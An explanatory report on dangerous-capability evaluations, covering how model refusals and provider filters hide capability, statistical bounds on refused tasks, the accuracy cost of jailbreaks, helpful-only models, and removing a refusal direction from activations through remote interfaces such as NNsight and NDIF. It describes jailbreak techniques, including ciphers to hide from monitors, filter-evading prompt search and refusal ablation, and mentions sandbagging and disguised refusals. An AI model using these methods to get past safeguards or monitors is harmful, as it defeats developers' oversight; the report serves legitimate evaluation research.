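# Removing refusal inside a model to measure the capabilities it hides

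## Why a refusal does not show that a model is incapable

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by planning work with a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Developers run them before releasing a model, and some also let outsiders, such as government institutes and specialist firms, test the model. The model is usually given a set of tasks with known solutions and scored on the share it gets right. The evaluator uses this score to produce a capability estimate, which is a figure, with a range, for the share of such tasks the model can do.

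Developers also train their models to refuse the kind of request these tests contain. A refusal here means any reply in which the model declines a request, whether or not it could have answered. A missing answer therefore has several possible causes. The model may lack the skill, it may have the skill and decline to use it, or a separate filter on the developer's servers may have stopped the request before it reached the model. A query-only evaluator, who can only send inputs and read outputs, often cannot tell which of these happened.

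A provider's filter can account for most of a model's missing answers. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pairings of a model with agent software on 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only 4%. That 4% is hard to interpret because the model could decline only the tasks that got past the filter. It declined about 7% of those (4 in every 60), and nobody knows what it would have done with the rest. Wintermute and colleagues could tell filter blocks from model refusals only because each provider's filter returned a recognisable message or code.

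A model can refuse a task without saying so. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports how fifteen models did on nine tests of persuasive skill. One test asked for short paragraphs arguing for a false factual claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of supporting it. A scorer who checks only whether the reader was persuaded would count those paragraphs as failed attempts. When the model did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on another test, in which a model must manoeuvre its conversation partner into saying a codeword, because it refused every round. It ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, so the zero is poor evidence that it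 lacks skill.

Searching replies for stock phrases used to catch most refusals. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 2 opened its refusals with a few fixed phrases, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 starts its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it is about to refuse. Small models often accept a request and then produce something useless, which even human labellers struggle to classify.

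### What refusal training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The model gets most of its knowledge from this stage, including knowledge the developer would rather it did not have. Developers then train the model on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies, which teaches it to follow instructions and to decline certain requests. The part of this training that teaches it to decline is called refusal training.

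Training a model to refuse probably leaves much of its earlier knowledge in place. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. So few examples cannot teach a model a field of science, so if it answers competently afterwards, it must have had most of that competence already. Suitably worded inputs, known as jailbreak prompts, can also bring back abilities that a developer believed it had trained away. However, some developers also use unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge rather than make the model withhold it. Where unlearning has worked, a model that fails a task may actually lack the ability.

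### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's list separately.

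Neither part overwrites the list it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream, which *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes as a shared channel that all the parts read from and write to. In simplified form, with r(ℓ, t) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and u(ℓ, t) for everything that layer adds:

r(ℓ+1, t) = r(ℓ, t) + u(ℓ, t)

After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a score for every possible next token. Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, someone with access to the model's internals can add their own list of numbers at one layer, and the input to every later layer will include it. Changing a model's behaviour this way while it runs is called activation steering.

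A list of d numbers is also a point in a space with d dimensions, and a direction in that space is a list v of the same size, scaled to length one. To find how far an activation r lies along v, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products:

z = v · r = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … + v_d r_d

In two dimensions, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction v = (0.6, 0.8) give z = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The activation's component along v is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting it leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v. Most of the edits discussed later change z and keep this remainder.

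Calling a concept a direction means claiming that z rises and falls with the presence of the concept, and that changing z directly changes the model's behaviour to match. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the concepts for which researchers have reported both. A refusal direction is one whose removal reduces refusal and whose addition causes it. Researchers usually find it by comparing average activations on requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers.

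All this rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists it among the field's core hypotheses, and it is still a hypothesis. A second hypothesis, superposition, complicates editing. Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, which is possible only if the directions overlap. Moving an activation along one direction will then shift it slightly along others, so an edit that lowers refusal may disturb the knowledge that the evaluator wants to measure.

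### What an evaluator can see and change

Evaluators and developers describe access with terms borrowed from software testing. The table takes its basic levels from Casper and colleagues and its finer detail from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Access | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can change |
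|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Inputs |
| Grey-box | Also some internals, such as token probabilities or activations | Inputs, and in Charnock and colleagues' scheme the sampling settings and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data |
| White-box | All activations, gradients and (in Casper and colleagues' definition) weights | Activations while the model runs, and the model itself through unrestricted fine-tuning |

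Weights are the fixed numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. Gradients show how an output would change if one internal number changed slightly. For measuring capabilities that a refusal hides, the most important distinction is between reading activations, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access, and changing them, which they class as white-box. Casper and colleagues add a category called de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. One example is a remote intervention interface, a service that runs an outsider's activation edits on the developer's machines and sends back the results.

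Papers use these labels differently, however. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means having the logs and system prompts of a deployed product but no view of the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues classify access to the helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones, as black-box because the evaluator only queries it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies access to that model as "outside-the-box", along with access to source code and training data. Readers therefore learn little from a report of "grey-box access" unless it also lists the operations the evaluator was permitted to perform.

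Casper and colleagues strongly influenced the current debate over access with a paper in January 2024, when the known outside audits of proprietary frontier models had relied mainly on queries. They argued that a model has far too many possible inputs to search, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter, and the result depends on those guesses. Queries also don't let an auditor study a filter separately from the model behind it, a problem the GPT-5.5 figures illustrate. An auditor with internal access can use gradients to search for failures, intervene on activations directly, or fine-tune the model to see whether a dormant ability comes back. The paper concluded that white-box access allows substantially more scrutiny than queries alone, and that auditors should always disclose what access they had.

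Much of their evidence concerns finding failures, such as an input that makes a model misbehave, and one example is enough to show that a failure exists. Estimating a capability requires measuring a success rate across many tasks, so the best tools for finding failures are not necessarily the best for estimating rates.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They value it because evidence from queries definitely belongs to the system under audit, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. This concern applies to activation editing, since an answer from a model with edited activations is, strictly, the answer of an altered model. Cen and Alur accept that queries do not suffice in every context, but their concern about attribution is fair. Anyone who edits a model to measure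 it has to show that the edit uncovered the ability and did not distort it.

Evaluation practice has changed slowly. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators were still often limited to querying models and given days when weeks would be appropriate.

### The range that refusals leave open

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 tasks. The model refuses 120, attempts the other 80, and solves 56 of them. Its compliance rate, the share of tasks it attempts, is 80/200, or 40%. Its score is 56/200, or 28%.

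Statisticians know this situation as missing data. Write a for the compliance rate, s for the share of attempted tasks that the model solves, and q for the share of refused tasks that it would have solved had it tried. The share p that it would solve if it attempted everything is

p = a·s + (1 − a)·q

Here a is 0.4 and s is 0.7, so p = 0.28 + 0.6q. The test gives no information about q, so q could be anything from 0 to 1, and p anything from 28% to 88%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) shows that, in general, with no assumptions about the missing outcomes, the width of the range equals the share that is missing. Adding more tasks of the same kind does not narrow the range. If a model refuses 1,200 out of 2,000 tasks, the range is still 60 percentage points wide.

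Evaluators usually report one number anyway, and in doing so they make an unstated assumption about the refused tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, counts refused runs as failures in one of its benchmarks. In the example, this method gives 28% and amounts to setting q at zero. That figure sensibly describes the product as the public meets it. Other evaluators drop refusals before scoring, which gives 56/80, or 70%, and assumes that the model would do equally well on the tasks it refused. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that in tests of bias, dropping refusals leaves a gap in the test's coverage whenever the refusal rate is above zero.

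Manski calls the assumption behind the 70% "missing at random" and considers it rarely credible outside ideal experiments. It looks especially weak here because a model refuses the tasks that look most dangerous, and those may well be harder than the others, easier, or different in some other way. The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's 91%, which covers only the paragraphs in which the model argued the false claim.

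Manski argues that a wide range accurately reflects what the data can support, and that the way to narrow it is to add defensible assumptions or collect better data. An evaluator may still object that a range of 60 points is useless. By Manski's account, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar worst-case treatment of survey non-response in 1954, and Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting values were too large to be useful.

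The model's true ability could be higher than 88%, because that figure assumes that the 24 failures among the attempted tasks were real failures. If ten of them were disguised refusals of the kind GPT-5.6 Sol produced, the missing share rises to 130 out of 200 and the top of the range to 93%. The model may have failed others because the prompt was clumsy, because it had too little time or the wrong tools, or because it was sandbagging (performing below its ability on an evaluation). The 88% is an upper bound only on the score the model would get if it attempted all 200 tasks under the same conditions and with the same effort. The bottom of the range is more reliable, though on multiple-choice tasks some of the 56 successes will be lucky guesses.

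Every refused task that the evaluator can turn into a proper attempt narrows the range by half a percentage point. Better prompts convert some refusals without special access, although a jailbreak prompt can also make a model's answers worse. Editing activations may convert more refusals, or do so with less loss of accuracy, but it affects only the model, not the filters around it. If filters caused the same share of the 120 refusals as Wintermute and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5, about 109 tasks would stay blocked until the developer switched the filter off, however well the edit worked. The case for giving an outside evaluator access to a model's internals therefore depends on how much further activation editing narrows the 60-point range than good prompting does, which someone has to measure.

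## Setting the baseline: what questions alone can establish

Giving an outsider access to a model's internals takes up the developer's staff time and weakens its security somewhat, so the evaluator should compare the result with the best score they could have got by asking questions. In the earlier example, a model refused 120 of 200 tasks and scored 28%. If activation editing brings the score to 65%, but careful prompting alone would have reached 60%, internal access added only five percentage points, even though the score rose by 37.

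Prompts can greatly affect a model's score even when it refuses nothing. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried ten ways of asking the same harmless questions of models made by their employer, Anthropic. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort scored 59.1% when told to answer straight away and 92.4% with the best of the ten prompts. Someone who tested an edited model with a good prompt and the original with a bare one could mistake those 33 points for an effect of the edit. Both versions need the same set of prompts, because the best of several scores is partly luck and a version tested with more prompts would have an advantage.

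### Rewording, permission and repetition

The easiest way round a refusal is to change the wording. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed how much wording matters by using it to cause refusals instead. A language model rewrote grade-school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, keeping the numbers and solutions the same. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the rewritten problems. This isn't a typical refusal rate, because the researchers tried up to five topics per problem until the model refused, but it does show that a model can refuse problems it is able to solve.

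An evaluator can also remove alarming words from a task. This works when the wording is what triggers the refusal. A task that is itself hazardous is harder to adapt, because replacing a dangerous pathogen with a harmless relative changes the question. The model's answer then shows what it knows about the relative, and the evaluator has to argue that this knowledge applies to the dangerous pathogen.

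Evaluators can also tell the model, truthfully, that the developer has authorised the test. The model cannot check this, and attackers can make the same claim, so developers have good reason to train models to give it little weight. Still, trying it takes almost no effort, and if the baseline omits it, critics could object that the evaluator never asked properly.

Asking again is cheap too. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request may meet a refusal once and an answer the next time. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, put each of several thousand questions to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B ten times and found some that it refused only in a minority of runs. If a model refuses a request with probability r on each independent try, the chance of at least one attempt in n tries is

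1 − rⁿ

If the model refuses a question 90% of the time (r = 0.9), asking ten times gives a 65% chance of getting at least one answer, but if it always refuses (r = 1), asking again doesn't help. The evaluator should score the first reply that isn't a refusal, because picking the best of several replies would give the model extra chances to be right and inflate the capability estimate.

### Multiple-choice questions

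Multiple-choice tests avoid refusal surprisingly well. The best-known test of dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. It has 3,668 expert-written questions with four options each: 1,273 on biosecurity, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

Epifantsev and colleagues gave these questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B in two forms. In the open-ended form, with the answer options removed, Llama refused in about 10% of runs and Qwen in about 1%. In the usual form, with four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter, both models almost never refused. In that form, they were about as accurate on questions they had refused when open-ended as on questions they had never refused.

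This result bears on q, the unknown success rate on refused tasks. For these two models and this kind of knowledge, the refused questions seem to have been no harder than the rest. Assuming that refusals are missing at random, which Manski distrusts in general, would therefore have caused little error here. The result doesn't show whether that assumption holds for larger models or practical tasks.

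Multiple-choice format reduces refusals mostly through the instruction to answer with a letter. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, showing the options without that instruction left about a 50% probability that the reply would start with the word that typically begins a refusal. Adding the instruction cut this to about 5%.

Epifantsev and colleagues then used a tuned lens, which estimates at each layer which token the model will output. In open-ended questions, Llama's refusal built up gradually from around layer 11. In multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, and no refusal developed. They also measured how closely Llama's activations aligned with a refusal direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Questions that the model usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended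 form and less than 0.04 in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03.

Removing the refusal direction hardly changed which answer letters Llama chose. An evaluator who applies directional ablation, which sets the part of an activation along the refusal direction to zero, should therefore expect little change in scores on the standard form of WMDP, because there is almost no refusal to remove. An unchanged score doesn't show that ablation failed or that the model has no further ability to uncover.

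The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the behaviour. Disabling the ten attention heads (parts of a layer's attention mechanism) that contributed most to Llama's choice of letter raised the probability of refusal only from under 1% to about 5%. In Qwen, refusal did not return, and the measurements along its refusal direction were weak and noisy.

Multiple-choice scores can also give an estimate of a closed model's knowledge. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, tested four commercial models on WMDP's chemistry questions and found very few refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then turned the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half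 of these, and the other three with 10–15%. Because o1 matched GPT-4o on the multiple-choice test but refused far more of the open-ended requests, an evaluator who counted refusals as failures would have rated o1 far less capable than GPT-4o.

Multiple-choice tests give a strong baseline for recall but a weak one for other abilities. Picking the right option is easier than producing the answer, and guessing alone scores 25% on questions with four options. Many of the abilities that worry evaluators, such as planning laboratory work or breaking into a network, don't fit a multiple-choice format.

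### What a jailbreak prompt costs

For the rest, an evaluator who can only query the model can use jailbreak prompts. Some encode the request or set up a role-play, while others come from a second model that rewrites the request until the tested model complies. But a jailbroken model may give worse answers than it otherwise could. Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the jailbreak tax and developed a way to measure it.

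They needed questions with known answers and a version of the model that would answer them freely. Hazardous questions usually offer neither, so the researchers made models refuse harmless subjects instead. They instructed Llama 3.1 models to decline biology or maths, or fine-tuned them to do so, and used the reworded maths problems on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Then they applied eight types of jailbreak and compared accuracy with that of the model before it learned to refuse. If B is the original accuracy and J is the accuracy among jailbroken replies that aren't refusals,

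jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

A model whose score falls from 80% to 60% has a tax of 25%. For Claude, the baseline B was measured on a third version of the problems, about unicorns and magic potions, so that a drop caused only by odd subject matter would not count as a tax.

The loss of accuracy from jailbreaking varied widely between methods. On grade-school maths, a method in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by about 91%. Cancelling the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, and fine-tuning the refusal away reduced it only a little. The ability had therefore survived the refusal training, and the jailbreak prompts themselves caused the loss. Prompts that got past refusals more often did not reliably produce higher or lower accuracy. With Claude, whose refusals came from its own safety training, the rewriting methods got answers over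 99% of the time, and the largest loss from any method was 26%.

Leaving refusals out of J separates the quality of the answers from the success of the jailbreak, but it also brings back the missing-data problem. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance preserved accuracy well, but it worked on less than 20% of the biology questions. The tax in that case is measured only on those questions, which may not resemble the others.

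A jailbreak tax can make an evaluator confidently wrong. Suppose a jailbreak prompt gets the model to attempt 100 of the 120 tasks it refused, and it solves 49 of them. With the 56 it solved earlier, it has 105 successes and 20 tasks still refused, so its score lies between 52.5% and 62.5%. But if the prompt carried a 30% tax, the model could have solved 70 of those 100 tasks, and the range should be 63% to 73%. The evaluator's range is only ten points wide and lies entirely below the right one. Dividing the 49 successes by one minus the tax would correct the range, provided that a tax measured on harmless questions also applies to hazardous ones.

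### Stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that the tax is lower for more capable models. Llama 3.1 405B lost about as much as the 8B and 70B versions. A year later, Zhu and colleagues found that the tax was lower for more capable models among Anthropic's.

The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They ran Opus 4.6 both in its standard setting and at maximum thinking effort. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked deployed systems, including testers at the British and American government institutes, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers. The five multiple-choice benchmarks covered graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), hazardous biology (the WMDP subset), virology (VCT), laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) and planning gene cloning (CloningScenarios). For every combination, the researchers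 tried all ten prompting styles with and without the jailbreak and kept the best score in each case.

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. The table gives both models' scores, with the benchmarks ordered by how much the models gained from being asked to reason before answering.

| Benchmark | Gain from reasoning, in points | Haiku 4.5: plain → jailbroken | Opus 4.6, maximum effort: plain → jailbroken |
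|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1.1 | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| ProtocolQA | 6.8 | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| VCT (text only) | 7.5 | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| CloningScenarios | 17.2 | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |

About two thirds of Opus 4.6's remaining drop in score comes from CloningScenarios. That benchmark probably has very few questions, since the plain scores on it are all multiples of 1/33. On the other four benchmarks, the average drop is about three points.

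Accuracy fell more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. Taken together, the models lost 21.8% of their accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP biology. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, since five benchmarks are few and differ in other ways. The pattern is also weaker for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, which lost about the same share of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond as on VCT.

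The two papers may disagree because they tested different jailbreaks. Much of the loss in the Claude study came from ciphers that the weaker models could not decode. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not, so the loss would naturally shrink as models improve. The methods that caused the largest losses in the Llama study had another model rewrite the prompt, and a stronger model may be no better at recovering a question that the rewriting has muddled. Zhu and colleagues used only fixed templates and gave each jailbreak ten chances to do well.

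A more serious limitation for evaluators is that the study measured the loss of accuracy on harmless stand-in questions, separately from whether a jailbreak overcomes a refusal. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. The exception is an automated search for text that carries a request past a filter. On three models, it got 92–100% of test exchanges through and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. But the answers to the 25 hazardous requests in that test weren't scored for accuracy, and exchanges in which the model refused would presumably have passed the filter too.

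Jailbreaks appear to lower scores more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that could use tools and delegate work. It scored 58.6% without jailbreaks, and nine jailbreaks cut that score by 40% on average. For the jailbreaks that used ciphers, the researchers told the model to stay in code throughout, as an attacker hiding from a monitor would have to. On average, it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. An evaluator working with the developer's consent doesn't need to hide, so the 40% figure probably overstates how much jailbreaks would lower the scores they measure.

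If the evaluator has a working jailbreak prompt, activation editing can therefore recover little accuracy on short question-and-answer tests of a strong model. It would have an advantage only where no prompt overcomes the refusal, or on long tasks where jailbreaks still substantially reduce performance.

### Asking a model that does not refuse

Nikolić and colleagues end by asking developers to give researchers versions of their models without the refusal training. Such versions are the main alternative to internal access. If the developer serves a helpful-only model through an ordinary query interface and switches off the filters, the evaluator doesn't need jailbreaks or access to the model's activations.

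Developers "frequently provide" models with reduced or removed safeguards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers also test such models themselves. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gives results on cybersecurity tasks for the model without safeguards.

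Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report results both before and after safeguards are applied. Results without safeguards estimate what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed, while results with them show what an ordinary user can get from it. A model with extensive knowledge that refuses reliably may be fit to offer as an online service, but the developer should not publish its weights. If a model has little knowledge, it may be safe today even if it complies with every request, but its safeguards would be a poor guide to how a stronger successor will behave.

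When Bowen and colleagues surveyed practice in early 2025, OpenAI's report on o1 was the fullest example of reporting results both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards, and outside evaluators also mostly tested models with safeguards. Some reporting has since improved. In July 2026, Anthropic reported both results for Claude Opus 5 on a test of running an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one autonomously, and the fully trained model refused.

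Labels such as "helpful-only" still need checking. Meta described some models in a 2024 cybersecurity study as running "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues point out that these models still refused. Anthropic checked for refusals in Claude Opus 4.6. According to its safety report, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, another model graded a sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort. Some of the transcripts came from a helpful-only version.

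To make helpful-only models, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama models on only 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on 39 open-ended chemistry requests fell from 80% to 8%, while its multiple-choice score on WMDP chemistry fell only slightly, from 54% to 52%. Its measured accuracy on the open-ended requests also fell slightly, from 18% to 15%, and the five models showed no clear trend. The researchers distrust that measure, partly because some models scored higher than their refusal rates should have allowed. Even so, removing refusals did not by itself raise the capability estimate.

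If an evaluator trusts the developer, a helpful-only model is probably the baseline that activation editing has to beat. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to plan a cyberattack, but an interface that lets outsiders switch off refusal creates the same danger.

A rival's helpful-only model is harder to rely on because it may differ from the model being evaluated. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so there may be no earlier version that lacks only the refusals. Bowen and colleagues point out that the developer then has to build a helpful-only model specially. That model may come from an earlier stage of training, or lose some skill in the extra tuning. Charnock and colleagues warn that even an ordinary pre-release model can change substantially between evaluation and launch.

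A developer who wants to look harmless could also give the evaluator a weaker model. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the model with the public product on harmless tasks, where the scores should match if the two are the same. But the scores could still match if the developer used unlearning to remove only the hazardous knowledge. The public product refuses the tasks that would reveal the difference, so the evaluator can't compare the two on those tasks.

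None of this arises when a rival publishes its weights, because outsiders can remove the refusals themselves. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) mentions that CAISI had already examined a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its weights. For a closed model, editing the activations of the deployed version has a clear advantage, because the evaluator can turn the edit off and check whether the model behaves like the one the public uses, including in what it refuses.

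## What the remote interface has to allow

An outside evaluator can switch an edit on and off in a closed model only if the developer applies the edit for them through a remote intervention interface. For the test, the interface must support five operations.

| Operation | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|
| Run prompts of the evaluator's choice | The evaluator compares requests the model refuses with requests it answers, then scores it on tasks with known solutions |
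| Read activations, or their averages, at named layers and token positions | The refusal direction comes from the difference between the two groups' averages, and some layers and positions show it more clearly than others |
| Change activations at every layer while the model writes its reply | Later layers can add back what an edit at one layer removed |
| Switch the edit off | The evaluator needs scores from the same model with and without it |
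| Repeat the run with other directions under the same settings | Removing a control direction, random or unrelated, shows how much any edit of this size changes the score |

Editing during generation is the hardest of these to provide. Every token of the reply has its own activations, so editing only the prompt's activations leaves the component along the refusal direction in the reply. The amount to subtract also differs from token to token. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation (3, 1) had z = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), while the activation (1, 0) has z = 0.6. Subtracting 2.6 from both would reduce the first to 0 and the second to −2.0. An interface that can only add a fixed vector therefore can't perform directional ablation, which requires reading each activation before changing it.

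The edit also has to run on the servers that hold the weights. If the developer instead sent each layer's activation to the evaluator for editing and waited for it to come back, a model with 80 layers would need 80 round trips per token. At 50 milliseconds per round trip, a reply of 1,000 tokens would take more than an hour.

### How NNsight and NDIF run an experiment

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a research system that sends the edit to the model instead. NNsight is a Python library for writing experiments on a model's internals. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a service funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs those experiments on large models.

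The researcher starts an experiment on their own computer, with a version of the model that specifies its parts and their sizes but has no weights. They write ordinary code that refers to, say, the output of layer 16, and NNsight records each operation instead of carrying it out. In one example, three lines of code set three numbers inside Llama 3.1 8B to 10, which changes the model's output from "truth" to "lie".

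The recorded operations form a graph in which each node is an operation and each link carries a value from one node to the next. Links called getters copy values from the model's calculation into the researcher's operations, and links called setters write the results back. To remove a direction at one layer, a getter would copy the residual stream, a few operations would compute and subtract the component along that direction, and a setter would write back the remainder. The graph can't contain loops, so a value from layer 40 can't change layer 10 in the same pass.

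NNsight then converts the graph to a standard text format (JSON) and sends it to NDIF, which passes it to the machines that already hold the model. As the model runs, NDIF carries out the researcher's operations at the points they specified. It discards intermediate values once they are no longer needed and returns only those the researcher marked for saving. NNsight then removes its attachments to the model, so the next user gets the unedited model.

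Running the edit on the server saves a lot of time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, an older service that sends activations to the user for editing. The two took about the same time when no edits were made, but NDIF was much faster when the researchers edited activations. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, NDIF was also faster than loading the model onto one's own machines.

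Researchers can also group several runs into a session, where later runs use values from earlier ones without downloading them. In principle, an evaluator could find a refusal direction, remove it and collect the edited model's replies in one session, receiving only text.

The *nnsight* software has developed since the paper, and PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now offers version 0.8.4. This version can access the model's internals at each step of text generation, keep an edit in place across runs, and process several prompts together with different operations on each. Together, these functions cover all five operations in the table.

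A developer of a closed model would still have to adapt NNsight. The copy without weights on the researcher's computer reveals the number and size of the model's layers, which many developers keep secret. The interface could instead offer numbered access points, and the developer's staff could check that they correspond to the right places. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could technically support their approach while keeping the weights secret, but NDIF does not give access to proprietary models.

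### Which models researchers can edit this way

The largest model shown on NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* page is Llama 3.1 405B. NDIF's *Get Started* page also mentions DeepSeek-R1 models but doesn't give their sizes. A June 2026 copy of NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists the full DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It marks that model and Llama 3.1 405B as "warm" and two smaller Llama models as "hot", which presumably means that NDIF loads the two larger models only on request.

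NDIF's hardware makes the 671-billion-parameter listing plausible. According to the June copy, NDIF uses one machine with eight H200 processors and several machines with smaller ones. These machines belong to Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NCSA's *Delta* page lists 141 GB of memory for each H200, or 1,128 GB for the eight. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB and fits. DeepSeek R1 would take 1,342 GB, so it fits on that machine only at lower precision, such as one byte per weight.

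According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator can use NDIF's computers. An evaluator without either could still use the software, since NNsight and the server code are free to install elsewhere.

*vLLM-Lens* describes a tool that handles even larger models. It is an add-on for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and was released from a UK government account on GitHub. Its developers used it on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, and ran three lie detectors over 371 samples in under four and a half minutes. On a 30-billion-parameter model, saving activations from one layer made generation about 20% slower than plain vLLM. The tool works only on the residual stream and applies steering vectors, so directional ablation might need an extra function. The developers say such additions are fairly easy.

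Given these results, the amount of computing required is a weak reason for a developer to refuse access. Security is a better reason, and the risk depends partly on what the interface returns.

### Raw activations or averages

Take again a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation. Suppose the evaluator wants activations at five token positions for 256 prompts, half of which the model refuses and half of which it answers. At two bytes per number, the raw activations take up

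80 × 8,192 × 5 × 256 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.68 billion bytes, or about 1.7 GB

If the host averages each group and returns only the two sets of averages, the total is

80 × 8,192 × 5 × 2 × 2 bytes ≈ 13.1 million bytes, or about 13 MB

The averages are 128 times smaller than the raw file, but the main reason to prefer them is that they reveal less. The raw file would still arrive in about 28 seconds at roughly 60 MB per second, the speed Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had when they compared NDIF with Petals.

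Raw activations show how each layer transformed each prompt, and someone trying to copy the model could use them as training data. One test would help them only a little, because it yields about 10 million numbers per layer, while a layer in a model of this shape has more than 800 million weights. The greater danger is that an interface open enough for research also lets a user extract weights directly. Many parts of a transformer multiply their input by a table of weights, so a user who can set that input to a single 1 among zeros and save the output can read one column of the table.

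Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, proposes to guard against model theft by limiting how much data can leave the service. Legitimate experiments can run mostly on the server and download very little. If the limit is low enough, he argues, stealing a very large model would take the combined bandwidth of all users for months or years, and an alert host would notice.

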